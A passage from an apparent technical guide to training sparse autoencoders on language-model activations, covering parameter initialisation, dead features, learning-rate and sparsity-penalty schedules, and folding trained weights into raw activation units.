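Constraining the decoder norm doesn't specify how to initialise the parameters. Initialisation matters because a feature that doesn't fire gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a feature that is inactive at the start may stay inactive for the whole run. The main recipes use quite different initialisations.

| Recipe | Decoder bias | Encoder bias | Decoder columns | Encoder | Threshold |
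|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | Geometric median | – | Random, length 1 | Parallel to decoder, rescaled | None |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 0 | 0 | Random, length 0.05 to 1 | Transpose of decoder | None |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 0 | 0 | Random, length 1 | Transpose of decoder | 0.001 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 0 | Set from data | Random, length about 0.58 | Transpose times n/m | t = 0.1 |

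### The decoder bias

Bricken and colleagues initialised the decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations, and Gao and colleagues later did the same. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the sample. Each activation has equal influence on it regardless of distance, so massive activations barely move it. Suppose the activations of ordinary tokens lie at distance 1 from their centre in random directions, and 1% of tokens have activations of length 100 that all point the same way. The mean is 1.0 away from the centre of the ordinary tokens, while the geometric median is about 0.01 away.

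Anthropic switched to initialising biases at zero in April 2024 without giving a reason. The choice probably matters little for most language models, but in some other networks starting at zero can leave many features dead. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many networks. They found almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

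Their explanation starts from the encoder output at the first step, when both biases are zero. Writing μ for the mean activation,

w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no token can push the output above zero, and the feature is dead before training begins. If it is large and positive, the feature fires on everything. The balance depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the root mean square distance of activations from μ. For random encoder rows and N tokens, the share of features that never get above zero is about

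Φ(−C/γ), where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, C is 4.26. The formula gives almost no dead features at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and the share can never exceed half.

TopK increases the number of dead features, because a feature's activation must also be among the k largest, and when γ is large the same few features fill the top k on every token. The share of dead features is then roughly Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m). With k = 64 and m = 8,192, that is 94% at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its features were dead at initialisation, as predicted. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for features that never get above zero and 0.89 for features that never reach the top k. Simon and colleagues rescale each token before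 computing γ, so a value computed from raw activations may not match theirs.

Training can fix this only as the decoder bias learns the mean, which is slow when the mean is large. At high γ, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK, an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to train dead features on the remaining error, revived features that other features had outranked in TopK, but not those whose outputs were always negative. Subtracting the mean from the data cut the share of features that were initially dead from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

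If the recipe subtracts the decoder bias from the input before encoding, starting that bias at the mean should have the same effect, since the encoder receives the same vectors. The geometric median should work about as well, because a constant offset shifts it as much as it shifts the mean. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 recipes don't subtract the decoder bias, so the correction has to go into the encoder bias, which would start at −w_i · μ. Stevens recommends starting the decoder bias at zero. That is reasonable for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train on all the ones they tested without dead features, but it is risky for vision models such as DINOv3, which was among the worst in their set.

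Subtracting the decoder bias can also suppress features. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reported that more than half of his SAE's features almost never fired and had nearly the same encoder direction. Anthropic later traced this direction to neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the subtraction, these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant input, so weights on them act as a second encoder bias, through which training pushes unhelpful features further below zero. Under Adam, weights on 100 neurons with a constant input of 0.1 each can lower a feature's output ten times as fast as the encoder bias alone. Even so, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the subtraction made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the model and layer.

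### The encoder bias

With random encoder rows, centred data and zero biases, each feature fires on about half of all tokens. An SAE with 131,072 features therefore starts with an L0 of about 65,500, and training has to reduce this to perhaps a hundred.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe runs a sample of the data through the encoder and sets each feature's initial bias so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the number of features. That fraction is 7.6% for 131,072 features and just under 1% for about a million. In both cases, about 10,000 features fire on an average token. In Anthropic's batches of 32,768 tokens, each of the 131,072 features fires about 2,500 times, so every feature gets a gradient from the first step.

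This can be implemented by computing w_i · x for every token in the sample, finding the value q_i that a fraction 10,000/m of tokens exceed, and setting the bias to θ_i − q_i, where θ_i is the starting threshold (zero for a plain ReLU). If the outputs are roughly normal, q_i lies 1.43 standard deviations above their mean for m = 131,072 features. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, about 760 then exceed q_i, which is plenty for estimating it. With 10 million features, only 10 do, so larger dictionaries need larger samples.

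The rule doesn't work for small dictionaries. At m = 16,384, it requires each feature to fire on 61% of tokens, more than it would with a bias of zero, and below 10,000 features it requires more than 100%. A smaller target, such as 1,000 active features, would make more sense for these dictionaries.

Anthropic thinks this initialisation is important for avoiding dead features but published no ablation. Theory gives a good reason to believe it. The bias cancels the constant term w_i · μ in q_i, so no feature can start permanently on or off, whatever γ is. The procedure thus corrects for the mean in the encoder, as centring does in the data, and Simon and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would be largest for the networks with the largest means.

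Gao and colleagues found that removing the encoder bias did not change the final error of a TopK SAE, though training converged slightly more slowly. They suspect the encoder's learning rate may have confounded the difference in speed. TopK fixes the number of active features by itself, whereas the bias helps determine that number in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic.

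A more ambitious approach is to adjust the biases throughout training so that each feature fires at a suitable rate. Chen and colleagues prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that such an algorithm recovers all the true features when the data follow their statistical model. They also report that a practical variant outperforms benchmark methods on language models of up to 2 billion parameters.

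### Decoder and encoder weights

All the recipes in the table start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and then train the two separately. This probably helps because a feature that starts this way adds something useful whenever it fires. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.04, so a feature whose row and column are unrelated fires on one direction and writes another. It mostly adds error, and training can reduce that error fastest by stopping the feature from firing.

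Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. With 131,072 features and k = 32, tied initialisation substantially lowered the squared error. With 2 million features, tied initialisation and AuxK together accounted for most of the reduction in dead features. With either or both, the number of dead features spiked early in training and then generally declined.

There is less reason to keep the encoder and decoder weights tied after initialisation. Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of trained features. He argues that the encoder has to avoid interference from similar features, while the decoder has to match the feature's true direction.

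A tied start creates a problem of scale in wide dictionaries. Take m random decoder columns of length r, let the encoder be their transpose, and set both biases to zero. Feature i contributes d_i (d_i · x) if d_i · x is positive and nothing otherwise. Summed over all the features, the vectors d_i (d_i · x) average (m r²/n) x, because random directions cover the space evenly. About half the features are active, so

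x̂ ≈ (m r²/2n) x

There is also a random error with expected square (m r⁴/2n) ‖x‖². The table applies these formulas to n = 512 with a plain ReLU. Each cell gives the initial reconstruction as a multiple of x, followed by the squared error relative to the error from always outputting zero.

| Features | Length 0.1, transpose | Length 1, transpose | Length 0.58, transpose times n/m |
|---|---|---|---|
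| 4,096 | 0.04, error 0.92 | 4, error 13 | 0.17, error 0.70 |
| 131,072 | 1.3, error 0.09 | 128, error 16,000 | 0.17, error 0.69 |
| 1,310,720 | 13, error 139 | 1,280, error 1.6 million | 0.17, error 0.69 |

With columns of length 0.1, the initial reconstruction is close to the right length at 131,072 features and 13 times too long at ten times the width. In April 2024, Anthropic said that the initial reconstruction loss rises with m, that this might cause problems for very large m, and that a better initialisation might remove the need for gradient clipping. Anthropic gave no derivation, but the formula would explain what it said.

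The formula also implies that the reconstruction has the right length when r = √(2n/m), which is 0.088 for n = 512 and m = 131,072. Anthropic describes its choice of column lengths as unprincipled, but its range of 0.05 to 1 covers the values the formula gives for dictionaries with 2 to 800 times as many features as dimensions.

In the January 2025 recipe, the decoder columns start at length 0.58 at any width m (the first published version mistakenly gave the bound on their entries as 1/n instead of 1/√n). The recipe corrects for width in the encoder rather than the decoder, by initialising the encoder to the decoder's transpose multiplied by n/m. In a plain ReLU SAE, the initial reconstruction of an input x would be about x/6 regardless of m. When the SAE's input and target differ, as in a transcoder, a transpose no longer makes sense, so Anthropic draws the encoder entries independently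 between −1/√m and 1/√m.

The n/m factor makes the initial encoder weights very small. At n = 512 and m = 131,072, no entry is larger than 0.00017, while Anthropic's default learning rate is 0.0002, so a single full-sized Adam step can overwrite the initial encoder row. This may do little harm, because the first gradient weights each token by how well it matches the decoder column and so points partly along that column. But the tied initialisation has less influence here than in the 2024 recipe.

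SAEs can still train adequately from a bad initial scale. Lieberum and colleagues used unit-length columns and an unscaled transpose for SAEs with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, where n is 2,304. The formula gives initial reconstructions about 230 times too long and a squared error more than 50,000 times the zero-output baseline, yet those SAEs trained well enough to release. The encoder biases can fix most of the overshoot, since lowering them by two standard deviations of the encoder output takes only about 600 steps at the full learning rate. However, many features could shut off together as the biases fall, and some may not reactivate.

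Gao and colleagues tested the effect of encoder magnitude only in TopK SAEs. Scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs made no difference with tied initialisation and slightly worsened results without it. This is limited evidence that scale is unimportant in other SAEs, because TopK has little overshoot to correct. For k = 32, n = 768 and m = 131,072, a similar calculation gives an initial reconstruction of 0.6x with unit-length encoder rows, against 85x for a plain ReLU SAE.

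Some recipes use data points instead of random directions. Stevens describes subtracting the mean from randomly chosen activations, then blending each with a random vector, weighting the activation by p and the random vector by 1 − p. He credits Anthropic with p = 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for one kind of crosscoder. The idea is that activations cluster in certain directions, so features that start there should be useful sooner.

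The blend depends on the input scale. With Anthropic's scaling at n = 768, an activation has length 28, while the random vector has length around 1. Even p = 0.4 then gives a vector that is almost entirely data, so the activation and the random vector should be scaled to equal length before blending. The result also needs rescaling to a sensible column length, because in a ReLU SAE with tied initialisation, columns of length 20 would make the initial reconstructions far too large.

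### JumpReLU thresholds

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001, equal to the width of the gradient window, and Lieberum and colleagues do the same. On Gemma 2 2B, the encoder outputs at the start have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so each feature still fires on 48% of tokens. The window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Each feature's output falls inside it on about 2% of tokens, or 78 in a batch of 4,096, which is enough to give every threshold a gradient from the first step.

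Starting the threshold at the window's full width also keeps the window above zero. If a threshold later falls below half the width, negative encoder outputs could lie inside the window and bias the gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by setting negative outputs to zero before applying the threshold.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and starts t at 0.1, which makes the initial threshold e^0.1 ≈ 1.1. However, 0.1 may be the intended value of the threshold itself, in which case t would start at ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3.

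The difference is large because the encoder bias makes every active feature start with an activation almost equal to the threshold. At n = 768 and m = 131,072, the encoder outputs vary by only about 0.003 before the bias is added, and the bias then raises each feature just enough to exceed the threshold on 7.6% of tokens. Adding up 10,000 decoder columns, each scaled by roughly the threshold, gives a reconstruction of about 1.4x if the threshold is 0.1 and about 16x if it is 1.1.

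This favours a threshold of 0.1, but the gradient window favours 1.1. The window has width 2, so it runs from 0.1 to 2.1 around a threshold of 1.1, and from −0.9 to 1.1 around a threshold of 0.1. Only the first range excludes negative outputs. The overshoot also shrinks roughly in proportion to n, so a threshold of 1.1 would be less extreme in a larger model. Anyone copying the recipe can compute the error on one batch with each threshold before training.

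### Holding the encoder and decoder in alignment

Tied initialisation aligns each encoder row w_i with its decoder column d_i only at the first step. *Aligned Training*, by Brzozowski and Chung, keeps part of that alignment throughout training. It uses the inner product a_i = w_i · d_i, which the rescaling symmetry leaves unchanged. A feature without biases can reconstruct a single activation perfectly only if a_i = 1. In trained SAEs, a_i clusters near 1 and near 0. Features near 0 tend to be harder to interpret, though the correlation between a_i and an automated interpretability score is modest, at 0.32.

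Their method trains a free vector A_i for each feature and computes the encoder row from it:

w_i = A_i + ((1 − A_i · d_i)/‖d_i‖²) d_i

Taking the dot product with d_i shows that w_i · d_i is always 1. The row w_i can still point in a different direction from the column d_i, which full weight tying forbids. In the paper's comparison, both methods reduced dead features, but aligned training improved reconstruction while tied weights made it worse.

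Aligned training cut the share of dead features from roughly 20% to nearly zero in ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. It also reduced dead features in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in a longer run of 500 million tokens. In a test of removing spurious correlations, aligned training did better than standard training at every sparsity level on Pythia, but slightly worse on Gemma when L0 was about 110 or less.

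SAEs from different seeds also agreed more than under standard training, with decoder columns in TopK SAEs of about 65,000 features having closer matches in the other run on average. Brzozowski and Chung argue that initialisation alone does not explain this, since the gap opens early in training. This argument is weak, because a difference in initialisation would also produce an early gap. They are less generous to Archetypal SAEs, a rival method, attributing their stability to every run starting from the same k-means clusters. Two runs with data-point initialisation may likewise agree only because they started from the same points.

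The evidence covers two fairly small models, and most runs used only 50 million tokens. A feature can also survive without starting at an inner product of 1. In Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the inner product starts at about 0.01, and very few features were dead at the end of much longer runs. The constraint also fixes only each feature's own gain. With random directions and zero biases, the sum over all features still overshoots by a factor of m/2n, which is 14 for 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. Combining aligned training with encoder biases set from data would therefore make sense, though Brzozowski and Chung don't test this.

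### Spotting a bad start in the training log

The simplest check is to run one batch through the SAE before training and compare its squared error with the mean squared norm of the inputs, which is the error from always outputting zero. A higher error means that the initial reconstruction overshoots or points in the wrong direction. An FVU above 1 is less conclusive because FVU compares the SAE with always outputting the mean activation. If the mean activation has norm 0.8 and the mean squared norm of the inputs is 1, an SAE that outputs zero has an FVU of about 2.8.

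L0 on the same batch should be near m/2 with zero biases, near 10,000 with Anthropic's data-based biases, and exactly k with TopK. A value near m means the biases are too high. A value near zero usually means the thresholds are too large for the encoder, which can easily happen when someone copies only part of a recipe. For example, with Anthropic's n/m factor and a threshold of 0.1 but an encoder bias of zero, the threshold is about 30 standard deviations above the typical encoder output, so no features fire. Anthropic's pre-activation penalty would probably fix this within several hundred steps, but without it the encoder gets no gradient.

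L0 can be normal even when the problem that Simon and colleagues describe is present, because average L0 is the same whether half the features fire on every token or every feature fires on half the tokens. A histogram of firing rates distinguishes the two cases.

Dead features take longer to show up. If a feature counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, the dead count stays at zero for the first 2,400 steps at a batch size of 4,096, so it helps to also log the share of features that fire on no token in a large batch. An early rise followed by a decline matches what Gao and colleagues saw in healthy runs. If the share stays high, it is worth measuring γ before trying resampling or an auxiliary loss, since neither removes a large mean.

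## Setting the learning-rate and sparsity schedules

Even a well-initialized feature can die during training if the sparsity penalty becomes strong before the feature has learned a useful direction. Most recipes therefore start the penalty coefficient λ at zero and raise it gradually. Many also raise the learning rate over the first steps and lower it to zero at the end.

Two benchmark papers each use one schedule for many SAEs so that readers can compare the SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) trains several architectures on 500 million tokens each, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains on synthetic activations whose true features are known. The table lists their schedules alongside those of the main recipes.

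| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Warm-up | Decay to zero | λ rises over | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | Last 20% | First 5% | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | Last 20% | Whole run | 32,768 |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | Depends on width | None | None | No λ | 131,072 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 steps | – | 10,000 steps | 4,096 |
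| McDougall and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 steps | – | 50,000 steps | 4,096 |
| *SAEBench* | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 steps | Last 20% | 5,000 steps | 2,048 |
| *SynthSAEBench*, L1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | – | Last third | First third | 1,024 |

The λ ramps differ far more than the learning rates. Gemma Scope raises λ over 10,000 steps, which is 1% of its shortest run and 0.3% of its longest, whereas Anthropic now raises λ until the last step. None of these λ ramps came with a published ablation. Some of the agreement between papers is also due to copying. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same schedule and batch size as *SAEBench*.

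### Learning-rate warm-up and decay

Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so early in training it is based on only a few batches. At the full learning rate in Lieberum and colleagues' recipe, an encoder bias could move by 0.07 in 1,000 steps, which is more than three standard deviations of the initial encoder output on Gemma 2 2B and enough to stop a feature from activating. Lieberum and colleagues instead start at a tenth of the full rate, which cuts the possible movement by almost 90% over the first 100 steps and by 45% over the first 1,000.

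*Specialization after Generalization* (2025) says its 5,000-step warm-up keeps features from switching off early and getting stuck. But it doesn't test this claim, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ without warm-up. The best argument for warm-up is probably that it requires almost nothing extra.

Learning-rate decay matters late in training. Once a feature is near its best direction, its gradient is mostly noise, but Adam still scales that noise up to steps of a similar size. This keeps the encoder row and decoder column fluctuating, and a lower learning rate reduces the fluctuations.

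Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, so they kept the learning rate constant. They save a moving average of the weights over about 1,000 steps (a coefficient of 0.999), which lets them use slightly higher learning rates. The averaging smooths the saved SAE, not the weights being trained, so it can't change which features fire during training.

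That difference may matter for dead features. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that the number of dead features fell when they decayed the learning rate of an SAE they had been training for the lowest error at a fixed compute budget. The best rate for that goal was about four times the best rate for training to convergence, so the original rate may have been too high for some features to stay active. Their test of decay measured tokens to convergence, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for dead features.

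SAEs can have few dead features even without learning-rate decay. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) holds the rate at 10⁻⁴ after warm-up and adds an auxiliary loss for dead features. None of its SAEs had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints. A constant rate also lets researchers stop a run at any point, without setting its length in advance as a decay schedule requires.

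The peak learning rate should depend on the width of the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of features. Going from 16,384 features to about a million would divide that rate by 8. Lieberum and colleagues used the same learning rate across that range of widths. If the rule carries over from TopK to JumpReLU, their narrow SAEs could have trained faster, or their wide ones were much closer to instability.

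Learning rates are also hard to compare without the number of steps. The sum of the learning rate over all steps roughly limits how far a single weight can move. This sum is about 66 for *SAEBench* and 68 for the shortest Gemma Scope runs, because *SAEBench* uses a higher rate for a quarter as many steps. It is only 9 for Anthropic's default run of 200,000 steps in April 2024.

### Why λ starts at zero

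At the start of training, no decoder column points along a real feature. With n = 768 and 131,072 random columns, the column closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16 with it. If the real feature adds a vector of length 10, in Anthropic's units, the projection of that vector onto the closest column has length about 1.6.

The L1 penalty lowers the best activation by λ/2. At λ = 5 the best activation would be 1.6 − 2.5 = −0.9, so the penalty pushes the feature to zero on these tokens. At λ = 1 it would be 1.1, so the feature stays active and can turn towards the real direction. Once the feature is aligned with that direction, its best activation would be 7.5 even at λ = 5. A high λ early in training therefore removes features that would have been useful later.

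Adam limits how fast features can die. Multiplying λ by ten changes the direction of most steps but doesn't make them ten times larger. In the April 2024 recipe, with columns of length 0.1, encoder outputs start with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Lowering a feature's output by four standard deviations through its bias alone would take 8,000 steps at the default learning rate, so a 10,000-step ramp lasts about as long as a feature could take to die.

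Lowering λ again would not revive such a feature, because in that recipe a feature whose output is negative on every token gets no gradient, and nothing else in the SAE can change its output. In recipes that subtract the decoder bias from the input, these features can revive slowly. Simon and colleagues tracked dead features in TopK SAEs on data with a large mean. Features that were dead because other features outranked them revived within about 200,000 steps. Those with negative outputs revived much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, none of them revived. Anthropic's 2025 recipe includes a pre-activation penalty to revive such features, so it should depend less on the ramp.

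Direct evidence for ramps is limited. In *SynthSAEBench*, L1 SAEs had no problem with dead features as long as λ rose gradually, but the paper gives no death rate for runs without a ramp. Its JumpReLU SAEs used the full sparsity penalty from the start and still had few dead features.

### Going from dense to sparse

A ramp also affects which features the SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs for 30,000 steps, moving L0 linearly to 11 over the first 25,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 still learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 ended with many incorrect ones.

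An SAE with too few active features can lower its error by mixing correlated features into one column. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Training therefore pulls the SAE away from the true features when L0 is too low, and the mixing is hard to undo afterwards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that too high an L0 does not pull the SAE away as strongly.

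This supports raising λ from zero, since L0 then starts high and falls. It also supports the TopK version of the ramp in *Specialization after Generalization*, which lowers k from 128 to 16 over 10,000 steps. McDougall and colleagues similarly lower the target L0 over 50,000 steps for crosscoders and other multi-layer models. However, the synthetic test is small, and its high starting point was less than twice the correct L0, whereas a ReLU SAE can start with half its features active.

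### Raising λ until the last step

Anthropic doesn't say why it lengthened the ramp from 5% of training to all of it, but the longer ramp probably helps the SAE learn rare features. In a 200,000-step run with a batch size of 4,096, a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens turns up about 4 times during the short ramp and about 80 times during the long one. With the short ramp, λ reaches full strength before the SAE has seen enough examples to find the concept's direction.

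The drawback is that the SAE spends very little time at its final λ. Only the last 10% of steps have a λ above 90% of the final value, and the learning rate is falling to zero during those steps, so they account for just 2.8% of the summed learning rate. With a ramp over the first 5% of steps, about 94% of the summed learning rate comes after λ has reached its final value.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) increases λ over the whole run and uses a cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate earlier. The share is then only about 0.2%. Such an SAE has little chance to adjust to the last increases in λ, so it is probably less sparse than its final λ suggests.

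Ramping λ up during training makes its values harder to compare between recipes. The penalty is weaker overall if λ reaches 20 only on the last step than if it stays at 20 for most of the run. Anthropic's notes mention values of about 10 in one place and a default of 20 in another, and a linear ramp from 0 to 20 happens to average 10.

During the longer ramp, the total loss can rise while the SAE improves, because λ is rising. A checkpoint from halfway through has trained only up to half the final λ, so it differs from the final SAE in sparsity penalty as well as training time. Doubling the number of steps also halves the speed of the ramp, which makes it difficult to test the effect of training length alone.

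Nobody has isolated the effect of the longer ramp. Between the two recipes, Anthropic also changed the activation function, the penalty and the initialisation. It raised the learning rate fourfold and the batch size eight- to sixteenfold, which roughly fits a common rule of thumb that Adam's learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size.

### Aiming for an L0 instead of a λ

*SynthSAEBench* adjusts λ automatically during training to reach a chosen L0. After each batch, a controller compares a running average of L0 with the target and raises or lowers λ by at most 0.03%, so doubling λ takes at least 2,300 steps. When L0 is moving towards the target, the controller makes its adjustments 100 times smaller. This is meant to keep L0 from overshooting the target, which matters if too low an L0 does lasting damage.

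McDougall and colleagues change the penalty itself. They replace λL0 with

λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target. This pushes L0 up when it is below the target as well as down when it is above. The push is also very strong early on. With 16,384 features, about half of them active, and a target of 100, its gradient is roughly 300 times that of the ordinary penalty at the same λ. They give no reason for lengthening the λ ramp from 10,000 to 50,000 steps, but this could be one.

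Anyone reusing their λ should check the scaling factor. They say their penalty's gradient roughly matches the ordinary penalty's when L0 is twice the target, but the printed formula makes it four times as large.

### Batch size, epsilon and clipping

Averaging over a batch makes the gradients of rare features tiny. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason for lowering Adam's ε. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and n = 768, and a feature fires once in a batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical gradient on one of its encoder weights might be 0.0036 for that token, which becomes 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ after averaging.

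Adam's step would be 27% too small with ε = 10⁻⁸ and 2% too small with the 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ that Gao and colleagues use. Lieberum and colleagues can use 10⁻⁸ at the same input scale because their batches are 32 times smaller, so the step for the same feature would be only about 6% too small. At Anthropic's input scale, the gradients are 768 times larger and ε hardly matters. But if the loss averages the squared error over the n coordinates instead of summing it, the gradients shrink by a factor of n and ε matters again. Gao and colleagues found little to gain from tuning ε once it was small enough.

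Clipping matters mostly for unusual batches. Suppose one batch has a gradient 50 times the normal size, perhaps because it contains several massive activations. Without clipping, Adam's running average of gradients would carry that batch forward and move a weight by the equivalent of about 27 full steps. The average of squared gradients would also stay high, roughly halving the size of the next several hundred steps. Clipping at the normal gradient length prevents both effects.

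In Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 runs, clipping substantially changed the error reached with a fixed compute budget but not the error at convergence. They trained their GPT-2 SAEs without clipping. Batch size showed a similar pattern, with little effect on the error at convergence when the other settings suited the batch size.

### When L0 is a poor guide

The number of active features (L0) can be a misleading measure for comparing schedules. In one case Anthropic reported, L0 fell by 30% while the squared error and the L1 penalty barely changed.

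Weak activations can explain this. In one of Anthropic's published runs at λ = 5, on an MLP in a four-layer model, about 70 features were active per token and their activations summed to 57, an average of 0.81. Removing 21 of the 70 would cut L0 by 30%. If those 21 made up less than 1% of the sum, their activations would average less than 0.027, a thirtieth of the overall average. Features this weak add almost nothing to the reconstruction, but each counts as much in L0 as the strongest feature.

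The learning-rate schedule probably has a large effect on weak activations. While the learning rate is high, noise in the weights can push a feature just above zero on tokens where it should be inactive, and decaying the learning rate would reduce that noise. Two schedules could therefore produce similar features but quite different L0 values. A histogram of activation sizes shows whether weak activations account for the difference.

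### A test of Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso independently tested Anthropic's January 2025 method using the SAELens library. On their synthetic data, a wide range of sparsity coefficients (λ) gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. This suggests the method doesn't need a precisely chosen λ, at least when the data have a clear correct L0.

They also trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 1 billion tokens to compare the JumpReLU recipe with BatchTopK. They measured how well 16 features could predict labelled concepts in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Both methods did poorly when L0 was very low, but JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK when L0 was high. The suggested explanation is that JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, while BatchTopK applies one cut-off to all of them.

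Because the experiment tests the recipe as a whole, it doesn't show whether the λ ramp, the tanh penalty, the pre-activation penalty or the data-based biases are responsible for the results. The comparison with BatchTopK also doesn't show that the recipe beats DeepMind's version of JumpReLU. *SynthSAEBench* got good results from a version close to DeepMind's after raising both the starting threshold and the width of the gradient window to 1.0. The wider window may therefore explain part of Anthropic's success, although the two papers used different data.

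### An order for tuning

The settings depend on each other, so the order in which to choose them matters.

1. Fix the input scale, batch size and number of tokens, and check that ε is well below the typical gradient of a rare feature. Changing any of these later can undo the rest of the tuning.
2. Tune the learning rate on a narrow SAE, in factors of two, with λ or k near its intended value. For a wider SAE, divide the rate by the square root of the increase in width. If the run is long enough to converge, also try a rate about four times lower.
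3. Start with a λ ramp over the first 5% of training and watch the number of dead features. If it climbs during the ramp, lengthen the ramp before adding an auxiliary loss. Keep at least some of the run at the final λ if the results need to be compared at equal λ.
4. Train at two or three values of λ and interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In Anthropic's published runs, raising λ from 2 to 10 divided L0 by between 5 and 10, so a 10% increase in λ lowers L0 by roughly 10% to 13%.
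5. Check that L0 isn't too low. With 32,768 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at an L0 of around 200 on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, well above the values below 100 that are common in public SAEs. Without labelled data, they suggest computing the average absolute cosine between decoder columns and choosing an L0 just above the point where it rises sharply. The curve is often flat over a wide range, so this is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one.
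6. Add a linear decay over the last 20% and repeat the final setting with another seed. If the change in L0 between schedules is no larger than the change between seeds, keep the simpler schedule.

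## Converting a trained autoencoder to raw activation units

A trained SAE needs inputs at the scale used in training, and the units of its feature activations depend on that scale and on the lengths of its decoder columns. Folding changes the weights so that the SAE works on the language model's raw activations and every decoder column has length 1. After folding, f_i(x) is the length of the vector that feature i adds to the raw reconstruction.

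### The formulas

To give every decoder column d_i length 1, Anthropic divides it by its original length ℓ_i, multiplies the feature's encoder weights w_i and encoder bias b_i by ℓ_i, and leaves the decoder bias unchanged. This is the rescaling symmetry with c = 1/ℓ_i, so the feature activation becomes ℓ_i f_i(x) and the reconstruction stays the same.

Suppose training used an input scale s, so that x = s x_raw. Dividing the biases b_e and b_d by s and leaving the weights W_e and W_d unchanged converts the autoencoder to raw units. Since W_e x_raw + b_e/s = (W_e x + b_e)/s, the feature activations become f(x)/s and the reconstruction becomes x̂/s.

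A JumpReLU threshold θ_i has the same units as the encoder output, so it becomes ℓ_i θ_i/s after both folds. If the SAE stores ln θ_i, as in Anthropic's 2025 recipe, the folds add ln ℓ_i − ln s to the stored value.

Some recipes also subtract b_d from the input before encoding. Lieberum and colleagues train this way and fold the subtraction into the encoder bias, which becomes (b_e − W_e b_d)/s. The code that runs the folded SAE must then not subtract b_d again.

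If training subtracted a mean μ before scaling, the encoder bias becomes b_e/s − W_e μ and the decoder bias becomes b_d/s + μ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fold the mean and standard deviation of their data into the autoencoder's parameters, then normalise the decoder columns and rescale the encoder to compensate.

The table applies both folds to one feature of a JumpReLU SAE with s = 0.1.

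| | As trained | Columns folded | Columns and input scale folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| Encoder row | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Encoder bias | −0.5 | −1 | −10 |
| Threshold | 1.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Decoder column | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Decoder bias | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Feature activation | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Reconstruction | (2.6, 3.2) | (2.6, 3.2) | (26, 32) |

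The feature activation goes from 2 to 40 although the SAE computes the same function throughout.

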